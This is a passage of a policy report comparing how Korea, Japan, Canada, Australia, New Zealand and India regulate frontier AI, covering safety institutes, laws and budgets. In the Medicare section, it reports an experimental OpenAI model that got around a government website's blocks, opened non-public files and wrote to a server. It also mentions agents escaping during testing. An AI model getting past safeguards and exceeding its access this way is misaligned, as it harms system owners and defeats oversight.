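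Only six of the Korean institute's staff carry out technical evaluations. Critics of this low staffing have used figures from Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker in the governing Democratic Party, according to *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026). Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) compares the six with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, and adds that the Korean institute has less money and computing power than Japan's. The British figure may include people who don't test models, since Narayan counted just over a hundred technical experts there, but even that is far more than six.

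The budget also shows the government's priorities. The science ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1 according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). Some imbalance is inevitable because data centres cost far more than researchers, but the small safety and trust budget has to pay for more than the institute.

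The institute's head, Kim Myung-joo, has larger ambitions for it. 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, reports that Korea hopes to inspect American and Chinese AI systems on behalf of both countries if they can't inspect each other's. Korea would first need many more evaluators, and it would have to persuade Beijing that an American military ally could be neutral.

### "Speed responsibility"

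The Korean government answered Amodei's September proposal within four days. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, wrote on social media that Korea was in no position to slow down. He argued that a country already in the lead can ease off, but one still catching up would lose its chance to create new markets if it did (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*). He wanted "speed responsibility" instead of speed control, with faster development and better brakes. On 6 October, he told the National Assembly that Amodei's warning was self-contradictory (이, 2026, *배경훈, 아모데이 AI 위험 경고에 "이율배반적"*).

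The argument about catching up is fairly strong for the models Korea has today. If EXAONE 4.0 took a small fraction of the compute of Grok 4, delaying its successor would do little to reduce the danger at the frontier. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University made a similar point in *美서 불붙인 'AI 감속론'…韓 "영향 제한적, 기회·장벽 공존"* (안, 최 and 서, 2026), saying that domestic models could not yet escape control and steal or destroy things. But the government wants Korea to reach the frontier, and if it succeeds, the argument will no longer hold.

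Kim Sung-hoon, the head of Upstage, one of the companies the government has supported to build a Korean foundation model, went further. At a seminar on 1 October, Kim said Korea should first acquire AI that can improve itself and only then consider slowing down (서, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위*). Amodei wants to limit this recursive self-improvement. If every country waited until it had the technology, any agreement would come too late to prevent the danger.

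Others in the industry worried more about who would write the rules. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru, sympathised with the call for a slower pace but feared that leading companies would use safety standards to "kick away the ladder" from those behind them. Kim proposes varying the standards with a company's size and a model's risk (김, 2026, *AI 감속론에 복잡해진 한국 전략…속도조절도 '차등 적용'*). Risk seems the better measure, since a small company can release a dangerous model. The Korean Act already comes close to Kim's proposal, because its compute threshold excludes every Korean developer.

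Yoo Chang-dong, a professor at the science university KAIST, proposed in the same article that companies continue research but test products thoroughly before release, as inspectors check a building. Such testing would help with most products, but not with agents that escape during internal testing, as OpenAI's did.

Korea has another interest in the pace of AI because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that AI chips use. Experts disagree about how a slowdown would affect them. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University thought weaker competition might reduce demand for data centres and memory. Choi expected the opposite, because AI safety research also needs a lot of computing power.

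### Who shapes policy in Seoul

The National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body of ministers and private experts, coordinates South Korea's AI policy. Its full-time vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said in *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"* (최 and 안, 2026) that the committee can have AI included in the government's annual assessment of each ministry and that it gives its opinion on AI budgets. A separate office of presidential advisers plans policy, and the science ministry carries out much of it. Ha also argued that Korea must be able to build its own frontier model in case foreign governments or companies cut off access to the best ones.

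Ha used to lead AI research at Naver, Korea's largest internet company, and Bae ran LG's AI laboratory. So both know how developers work, and unsurprisingly, they want Korean developers to catch up.

The committee organised the October seminar and adopted Bae's "speed responsibility" as its approach. About 70 people from ministries, the safety institute and other public bodies attended (김, 2026, *국가AI전략위, AI 개발 속도 논의…'속도 책임론' 강조*). The named speakers were officials, academics and company executives. Lee Han-ul of AIM Intelligence, an AI security company, urged Korea to develop its own ability to evaluate and control models.

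Civil groups play a smaller part. In an interview in early December, Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs an association for AI ethics, said that Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China and needs a central body responsible for safety (박 (2026), in *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야*). The comparison with China is reasonable in terms of enforcement, since Chinese officials can stop a chatbot from being released to the public, while Korean officials were not collecting fines.

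Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between late June and early August 2026, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party wants the state to designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. This would let officials act on a dangerous model even if it took little compute to train. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would make companies set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems.

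The government has been less keen on new duties. On 6 November the committee decided that ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones, except in defence and national security, which the Act doesn't cover. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that lawmakers had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, so some coordination was overdue. The committee still allowed for fast legislation if misuse of AI put people's lives or basic rights at real risk and existing law was inadequate. It also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the national AI plan.

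In early December, a study group that the science ministry had run for about eight months was also leaning toward minimal regulation, partly because AI services had caused no notable problems, according to *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로* (박, 2026). Its draft would clarify who counts as a developer or a user. It would leave agents to current law and voluntary guidelines, on the ground that no country yet regulates them. This is true of binding law, though China already has guidelines. Critics replied that companies and the government itself were about to offer agents to the public. Some people were also asking for a longer grace period, which would leave the Act without fines for a second year.

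*어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that the current law leaves companies unsure who has which duties and gives victims no clear procedure for establishing responsibility when an agent causes an accident.

### What Korean companies have promised

Naver published a frontier safety framework covering loss of control and misuse in 2024, around the time of the Seoul AI summit. Naver aims to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their abilities have grown sixfold, which it estimates roughly from computing power. For misuse, it considers what a system is for and how strong its safeguards need to be, and may restrict access or withhold the system. The framework is more precise than the Act about timing, but Naver decides for itself whether a system has passed.

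Samsung signed the same international commitments at Seoul and appears to have been among the eight companies that had not published a framework. LG did not sign them, but it reports each year on how it applies its own AI ethics principles, which cover a much wider range of subjects than catastrophic risk.

### Japan asks companies to cooperate

Japan's *AI Promotion Act* began to take effect on 4 June 2025 and was fully in force by September. It has no compute threshold or separate category for frontier models. Most of its articles set out duties for the government. Oh-Ebashi (2025), a Japanese law firm, lists these duties as support for research, shared data centres, training, guidelines that match international standards, and the investigation of cases in which AI has caused harm.

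Japan's AI law requires little of companies. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains that Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures, and Article 16 lets the government give them guidance and advice. The government may also publish information about a case. Under Article 25, the government's AI headquarters can ask anyone for cooperation when it considers this especially necessary, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*.

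If a developer's model helped criminals attack Japanese hospitals, officials could investigate, ask the developer for its test results, advise it to add safeguards and publish their findings. If the developer refused, this Act would not allow them to fine it or order it to withdraw the model. Other laws, such as those on hacking and negligence, would still apply.

Japan deliberately left out fines. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* traces this choice to "agile governance", the idea that detailed rules made in advance soon go out of date in a fast-moving field and can hold back innovation. Under this approach, the government prefers guidelines, which it can revise quickly. Japanese companies also tend to follow official advice, because they deal with the same ministries for years and want to protect their reputations. Guidelines will probably work less well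 on a foreign frontier developer, which has fewer such ties and may know more about its model than the officials advising it.

Japan's AI guidelines for business tell developers, providers and business users how to manage risks, but a company can ignore them without breaking the law. The guidelines have changed faster than most laws could. The economy and communications ministries published version 1.2 in March 2026, and it is the first to cover AI agents explicitly, according to Timewell, a Japanese company that sells AI services. It has 42 pages of main text and 185 pages of annexes.

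Taiwan and Vietnam passed quite different AI laws in December 2025. Taiwan's basic act resembles Japan's, with principles for the government to follow and no fines for developers. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk and places binding duties on suppliers of the riskier ones. Like Korea's rules on high-impact AI, it mainly addresses how people use a system.

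### Japan's institute and companies

The prime minister heads Japan's AI headquarters, and every cabinet minister is a member. According to White & Case, two bodies sit under it, a team of experts and a promotion council led by the minister for AI strategy. Business federations take part through advisory councils and consultations. Keidanren, the largest, has generally preferred guidelines to laws.

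Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology. The institute publishes guides on evaluating models and testing their safeguards by attacking them, and it works with foreign institutes. Like its Korean counterpart, it can't compel a developer to hand over a model. Such limits are common; Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies they studied had the power to act on its own findings.

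Japan's first *AI Basic Plan*, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, aims to expand the institute to about 200 staff, the size of Britain's AISI, Timewell reports. The plan also envisages more than 1 trillion yen of investment in AI and a government AI system for 100,000 officials. More evaluators would help Japan advise companies and understand foreign models, but only if developers agreed to share those models.

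Japanese developers have mostly built smaller models than the leading American developers, often for use in Japanese or in particular industries. Under the G7's voluntary Hiroshima Process, SoftBank, NTT, NEC and Fujitsu have published accounts of how they manage AI risks. SoftBank also has a large stake in OpenAI, so it stands to gain from rapid progress in America as well as in Japan. Its founder, Masayoshi Son, has made superintelligence the group's goal.

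The Japanese government's view of the September call is less clear than Korea's. Japan's law and basic plan both commit the government to promoting AI, and in 2026 it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos, so it has shown more interest in obtaining frontier models than in delaying them. If it supported a slowdown, it could offer its institute's help with testing and ask Japanese companies to join, but it would need a new law to compel them.

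## What became of the plans for binding rules in Canada and Australia?

Canada and Australia each planned a law requiring AI developers to manage the risks of their systems. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament, and Australia's government shelved its proposals that December. Six months later, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Australia now intends to place binding duties on frontier developers, while Canada has proposed a law on chatbots and hopes an international board will deal with frontier models.

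### A Canadian bill with critics on every side

The Canadian government introduced the *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (AIDA) in June 2022, as part of a larger bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and the drafters were thinking mainly of systems that make decisions about people, such as software that screens job applicants. AIDA would have required a company responsible for a "high-impact" system to assess the risks of harm and biased output, reduce them and monitor the results. The company would also have had to publish a plain description of the system and tell the minister if material harm was likely. The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered the company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

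Under Canada's proposed law, a company that knowingly or recklessly released a dangerous system could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5% of its global revenue, whichever was greater, if the system caused serious harm. Korea's law, by comparison, caps fines at about US$20,000.

AIDA left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. In November 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, proposed amendments that listed the high-impact uses and added duties for general-purpose AI. Developers would have had to assess and reduce a general-purpose system's risks before first making it available. These duties would have covered the models behind ChatGPT but done little about an agent that escaped during internal testing, because they were tied to release.

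Civil society groups thought AIDA was too weak. They complained that the government had not consulted the public before introducing it, that it exempted national security bodies, and that the ministry in charge of promoting the AI industry would also regulate it. Dozens of groups and experts asked the government to withdraw AIDA or separate it from the privacy bill. Large technology companies thought AIDA's definitions were too broad and would burden harmless products. Some Canadian founders disliked even voluntary rules. When the government published a code of conduct for generative AI in September 2023, Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify refused to support it and said that Canada needed builders more than referees.

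Yoshua Bengio told the Canadian House of Commons industry committee in February 2024 that Parliament should pass a law at once, even an imperfect one, because AI as capable as people might be only a few years away. He suggested starting with a register of all systems above a certain level of capability, and he wanted developers to bear the cost of showing that their systems were safe.

Cohere, Canada's main developer of general-purpose models, was less worried about catastrophe. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said in 2023 that talk of human extinction distracted people from nearer dangers such as misinformation. Cohere still signed the voluntary code and, later, the international commitments made at Seoul. It had some reason to prefer Bengio's register to the government's amendments. A register with a high threshold might have left Cohere out, while the amendments had no threshold and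 would have applied to Cohere as much as to OpenAI.

The committee was still working through the bill on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced he would resign and prorogued Parliament, which ended all unfinished government bills. The timing was unrelated to AI, but the government later chose not to revive AIDA because of its views on AI policy. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said the country had paid too much attention to warnings and regulation and should concentrate on the economic benefits.

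Even if Parliament had passed AIDA at the start of 2025, its main duties would probably not have applied when OpenAI's agents escaped in the summer of 2026. The government had expected to need at least two years after the bill passed to write the regulations and bring them into force.

### Canada's institute, chatbot bill and proposed board

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It is part of the industry ministry and pays for research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation that funds much of Canada's AI science. Like most such institutes, it cannot compel a developer to give it access to a model.

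Solomon also appointed a task force in September 2025 to advise on a new national AI strategy, which he later delayed until 2026. The task force's themes included safe systems and public trust, along with research, adoption, computing power and support for Canadian companies.

The legislation that followed addresses a narrower problem. On 10 June 2026, the government introduced Bill C-34, which would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, welcomed the bill but said its effect would depend heavily on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted the government to do more about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. In September, Solomon promised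 that Canada would have a technology regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*).

Chatbots had become an urgent subject in Canada after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* (2026) quotes a critic's advice for anyone wondering how well the industry's voluntary standards work: "Go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge". The case is a strong argument for imposing duties on companies whose chatbots talk to the public. But a law written around conversations with users would probably not cover an agent that attacks a computer network while its developer is still training it.

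Canada responded to the September call for a slowdown by proposing more international oversight. Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, and Solomon raised the idea with his G7 counterparts. The new body would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney also signed a statement by 20 countries on the risks of frontier AI. The same day, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

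The Financial Stability Board brings together central banks, finance ministries and financial regulators. Its recommendations have no legal force until its members apply them at home, which they can do because nearly all of them already have banking laws and regulators to enforce them. Canada has no equivalent for frontier AI. If a similar board for technology judged a model too dangerous to release, the Canadian government would need a new power to keep it off the market, and the United States, which has authority over most of the developers, might not belong to the board.

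When reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to the chatbot rules and to a $150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI, which he called "very leading", according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). Bengio founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, in 2025 to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The investment is three times the safety institute's five-year budget. It may be Canada's most useful contribution, since a safer way to build AI would help every country, although other developers would not have to adopt it.

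By December, Solomon was more insistent, telling reporters at a cybersecurity conference that countries needed to set up the board very quickly (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

### Australia's ten guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails". Organisations that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have to:

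1. set up and publish a process for accountability;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models before deployment and monitor them afterwards;
5. make sure that people can control a system or step in;
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI or with content it made;
7. let people affected by a system challenge its results;
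8. share information about risks with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check that they comply with the other nine.

Most of this was about uses of AI in fields such as hiring and health care. The government treated general-purpose models separately because nobody can list all their uses in advance. It proposed to count advanced general-purpose models as high-risk whatever their purpose. It also suggested applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, and asked for views on that. This would have avoided Korea's difficulty of choosing a compute threshold, but it would also have covered small models that could do little harm.

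At the launch, Husic said a person must be able to take over from AI "at any moment", according to an Australian Government transcript. He gave the public four weeks to comment. The proposals paper left open whether to amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that other laws could draw on, or write a single AI act with its own regulator.

### The turn to existing law

Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election, and his successor, Tim Ayres, was less committed to the guardrails. In August the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing them until officials finished reviewing gaps in current law. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and feared that poorly designed rules would reduce the gain. It considered AI-specific regulation a last resort, for cases where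 the government could neither adapt existing rules nor write new ones that applied to any technology.

The government took much the same position in its *National AI Plan* of 2 December 2025. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that pausing the guardrails gave business what it wanted, while unions got some of what they had asked for on the treatment of workers. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the government said that Australia already had strong laws on matters such as consumer protection, privacy and online abuse, and that most of them apply whatever technology a company uses. It also said that existing regulators knew their own fields, and that targeted changes would be more flexible and give businesses more certainty. It added that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

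Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, objected that the government had abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation". He pointed out that they came from two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, which had found existing law inadequate for the risks of AI. Before the election, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety had published an open letter in which experts asked for a safety institute and an AI act. Crikey (2025) argued that the government was out of step with public opinion.

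The government had a reasonable case on everyday uses. Australia already has discrimination laws and regulators who understand lending to deal with a bank whose software unfairly refuses loans, so a second set of rules might add little. The case is weak on frontier models, because the plan has each regulator deal with AI in its own field, and none is responsible for the training of general-purpose models. Such models come close to meeting the Productivity Commission's own test for a last resort, since it is hard to see which existing law officials could adapt to a model that escapes from its developer.

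The plan gave this part of the problem to a new AI Safety Institute, which Ayres (2025) had announced a week earlier. The institute's budget was about A$30 million. It studies "upstream" risks, which come from a model's abilities and how its developer built it, and "downstream" harms to people who encounter AI in use. It tests models, shares what it learns with ministers and regulators, and works with foreign institutes. It advises regulators on whether companies obey Australian law but cannot punish them.

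Experts who welcomed the institute worried that downstream work would take up its time. In Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute*, Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland said its leader should focus on frontier AI and have credibility in Silicon Valley, because the institute would have to negotiate with companies for access. His colleague Alexander Saeri said the institute needed money for computing power as well as staff. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, later said the institute was running and testing the most powerful models. But the institute did not discover the attack on a government website in June 2026.

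### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, Australia. It reached a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked some of its requests, the model found a way around the blocks. It opened files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). OpenAI said it used the model only for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its products. The government believed that the model had obtained no personal information.

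OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, on 10 September, by writing to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, took another five days to pass the message to the national cyber security centre. A duty on developers to report incidents would therefore fix only part of the problem. The government also needs an office that expects such reports and can act on them within hours.

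The ten guardrails might not have prevented the breach. Their requirements for testing and human control might have made OpenAI more careful, if they had covered a model it had not released in Australia. But under the policy that replaced the guardrails, OpenAI had no specific duty to report what its agent had done, and no Australian regulator was responsible for making it report.

### Australia reopens the question

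Australian ministers had begun to change course before they knew of the breach. Inside Story reports that the Labor Party was divided between members who wanted minimal regulation and legal exemptions to attract frontier companies and those who wanted tight control. According to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), Charlton was still saying on 10 July that existing agencies and laws, strengthened where necessary, would deal with AI safety. Five days later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI, which the government expected to turn into law in early 2027.

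*AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, describes these standards as mostly about data centres. Large ones would have to pay for their own new power supply, use water efficiently and reduce their demand when the grid was under strain. Albanese also created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. In a speech with the same title, published by the Prime Minister of Australia, he argued that Australia can set terms because it has plenty of the land and energy that AI companies need. This gives it a better bargaining position than most middle powers have, but only with companies that want to build there and have not yet found somewhere else.

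In September the breach became public and the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slowdown. Albanese signed the same statement as Carney. He also urged the United States and China to agree on a global pact, similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, so that humans "remain in control", according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026). He did not ask for slower development in Australia, where the government was trying to attract frontier companies.

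In October, a parliamentary committee with members from both main parties went further, recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents, much as Amodei had proposed. It also wanted companies to show new models to security agencies early, as a condition of training them in Australia. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee for the breach and said the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents.

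On 10 November Albanese announced six duties for frontier developers that want to operate in Australia (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). A developer would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks, report cyber incidents to the government and allow independent assessment of its models. It would also have to publish a safety and security framework and adapt as the standards change. A new AI safety regulator could impose heavy penalties.

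These duties cover fewer companies than the guardrails but are stronger where the danger is greatest. They apply during development, which is when the OpenAI agent escaped, and they require an outside assessment, which neither Korea nor Japan does. Albanese said of AI, "You can't turn it off and pretend it isn't happening" (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards*, 2026).

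Australia's six safety duties are only a plan for now. The government defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, a definition that a court would find hard to apply without a more precise test. It had not given penalty amounts or a date for introducing the bill, and it promised more consultation first, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). OpenAI has reason to comply because it is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney, but Australia, like Britain and Korea, would have little power over a foreign laboratory that does no business in the country.

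The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. One, EconoTimes reports, is to examine a "failure to prevent" offence, which would punish a company if its model behaved harmfully and it had neglected sensible precautions. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, which makes a company guilty if its staff pay a bribe and it lacked adequate procedures to stop them. Applied to AI, the offence would avoid the problem that an agent can't be put on trial and its developer may truthfully say that nobody told it to break in. However, as with the duty to report incidents, officials have only agreed to consider it.

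Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the duties but said a regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain by attracting model training. She named copyright as the main barrier. The government has refused to let developers train on Australian works without permission, and the parliamentary committee wants creators to be paid. Australia may therefore have to choose between protecting its artists and gaining more influence over AI laboratories. Arabia is partly right, since inspectors can visit a local data centre more easily than one in Texas, but a regulator could also make testing a condition of selling to Australians.

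The committee's final report, published in late November, supported both the regulator and frontier training in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do the training, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. It made more than 40 recommendations, including a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. None is law yet (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*).

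### New Zealand

New Zealand has never proposed a law like AIDA or the Australian guardrails. Its first national AI strategy, published in July 2025, mainly aims to persuade businesses to use AI, and the government chose to rely on existing privacy, consumer protection and human rights laws. The government argued that a small country gains more from adopting foreign AI than from developing its own, and that new rules would discourage firms that were already hesitant. Later that year, more than twenty experts wrote to the leaders of both main parties, asking them to agree on regulation that would outlast a change of government. New Zealand has much less to offer frontier developers than Australia, so its best chance of binding them may be to copy Australia's duties once they exist and let companies meet both countries' rules with the same tests.

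## How do India and Singapore weigh frontier risk?

India and Singapore have no frontier developers, and both governments have mainly wanted their people and companies to use AI more. In November 2025 an Indian government committee concluded that the country didn't need an AI law, but ministers changed their minds during 2026 and officials are now drafting one. Singapore still relies on voluntary guidance, but it has done more about frontier risk than India, mostly by testing models and bringing American and Chinese researchers together.

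### India's guidelines

The Indian government has gone back and forth on AI regulation. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering an AI law. In March 2024 it ordered companies to get its permission before deploying certain models, then withdrew the order after sharp criticism, according to Carnegie India (2024). *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025) returned to the government's 2023 position. A committee of officials, academics, lawyers and people from the technology industry revised an earlier draft that had drawn more than 2,500 comments, and the IT ministry published the final version on 5 November 2025.

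The committee wanted India to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. If a bank's software goes wrong, the central bank deals with it. If someone impersonates a politician with a deepfake, the police can use existing computer and criminal law. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law "at this stage", but it asked ministries to look for gaps in existing laws. For example, it wanted the ban on prenatal sex tests reviewed, because someone could get around it by misusing an AI model that reads scans.

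One of the committee's seven principles is "innovation over restraint", which puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. The committee advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they were necessary, and to start with voluntary measures that might become compulsory later. In December 2025 the Indian government said that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Press Information Bureau, 2025), but guidelines have no legal power to forbid it.

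As in Australia, leaving AI to existing regulators works better for loans and deepfakes than for frontier models, whose dangerous abilities don't fall within any one sector. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions across twenty jurisdictions addressed how AI systems are used nearly four times as often as what the systems can do, so authorities have to wait for harm before they can act.

Ravindran and colleagues list loss of control among six main kinds of risk, and even consider AI systems that invent covert ways of communicating and work together against people's interests. They recommend that people review an AI's output at critical points, and that operators consider circuit breakers and automatic limits where the system is too fast for human review, as in high-speed trading. They also recommend regular tests, monitoring and audit trails for critical sectors. These rules are sensible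 for an Indian bank or power company but, like China's circuit breakers, they would do little about an agent that had already escaped.

The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, which would draw on local databases that regulators and other authorised bodies would keep in a common format. Companies could report their own mistakes confidentially and without fear of penalties. Aviation has used this kind of reporting for decades, and it works well when companies want to learn from each other. It would do less to get a developer to promptly report an embarrassing model escape.

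The database would also affect which risks officials notice, because the committee wanted India to assess risk using evidence of actual harm. It would soon include thousands of deepfakes and frauds but no catastrophe until one had happened, so officials who relied on it would tend to underrate catastrophic risks.

### A safety institute spread across universities

Ravindran and colleagues recommended a small, permanent AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser and advised by a committee of experts. The government created the group in April 2026 but named it the AI Governance and Economic Group, according to Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it instead, according to AskFuzz's *India develops well calibrated AI law framework*, which relays reporting by the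 newspaper Business Standard. The changes of name and chair suggest that promoting AI is a large part of the group's job. Officials told Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, that the group would put most of its funding into a few uses in health care, farming and education, and expected measurable results within 12 to 18 months.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is "a virtual network of institutions", each with its own problem to solve, as Vaishnaw described it in Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. Britain's AISI, by contrast, is a single laboratory. In India, a central office coordinates the work, and universities do most of the research. IIT Jodhpur, for example, develops systems that detect deepfakes. Nadkarni reports that the government's wider programme on safe AI supports thirteen projects, in areas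 such as bias, privacy, explaining a model's decisions, deepfakes and risk assessment.

A network of campuses is cheap, suits a country with so many languages, and lets India use researchers who would never move to Delhi. It is less suited to testing a frontier model before release, which takes one team with secure computers, a lot of computing power and a steady relationship with the developer. A company would hesitate to share an unreleased model with a dozen campuses, and the institute has no power to demand access because the guidelines leave enforcement to the sector regulators.

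### Why India puts access first

India's government is concerned that a few foreign companies control the best models. It wants to spread AI through farming, health care, schools and manufacturing. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, issued for the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in Delhi, says this is so the benefits don't stay with "a handful of firms or geographies". By then the government was offering researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) at subsidised rates, and it aimed for 100,000.

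To build skills, India's government supports 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates in AI. Nadkarni reports that Nasscom, the trade body of India's IT industry, classified nearly 70% of young technology workers as proficient with AI but only about 23% as "AI-native", a stricter standard that includes the judgement to build and supervise AI systems. India's IT companies have good reason to worry about that gap because they sell programmers' work to clients around the world.

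Local harms are also easier to see than a future catastrophe. In August 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered social media platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked a cabinet minister and his family to wrongdoing. Ravindran and colleagues drew attention to children and to women, who suffer most from deepfakes, and advised regulators to prioritize "real and present harm".

The fear of losing access became more concrete in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, so it shut both models down for everyone for almost three weeks, according to *Explained* (Aishwarya Lakshmi T, 2026). *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that Indians responded by proposing a $5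 billion annual fund to build the country's own AI and calling for the use of open-source models. Some criticized Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, who in 2024 had advised India not to build "one more LLM" (large language model) and to become the "use-case capital of the world" instead, according to *Why Nandan Nilekani is facing social media heat after US Anthropic curbs* (Business Today, 2026).

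In June, an Indian minister could therefore point to a real case of lost access, but the Hugging Face hack had not yet happened. The order of priorities was reasonable on that evidence. It is harder to defend now, after agents attacked organisations over the summer that had nothing to do with their tests.

### India decides that it needs a law

Vaishnaw had called for a new law even before the June cut-off, arguing that the world of AI was very different from that of 2000, when India passed its main internet law (Azdhan, 2026, *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law*). On 9 July the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said that drafting would begin. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It would cover AI safety, deepfakes and psychological risks, as well as skills and inclusive development (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper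 On AI Regulation Within A Month*). Vaishnaw wanted technology companies to carry much of the responsibility for preventing harm.

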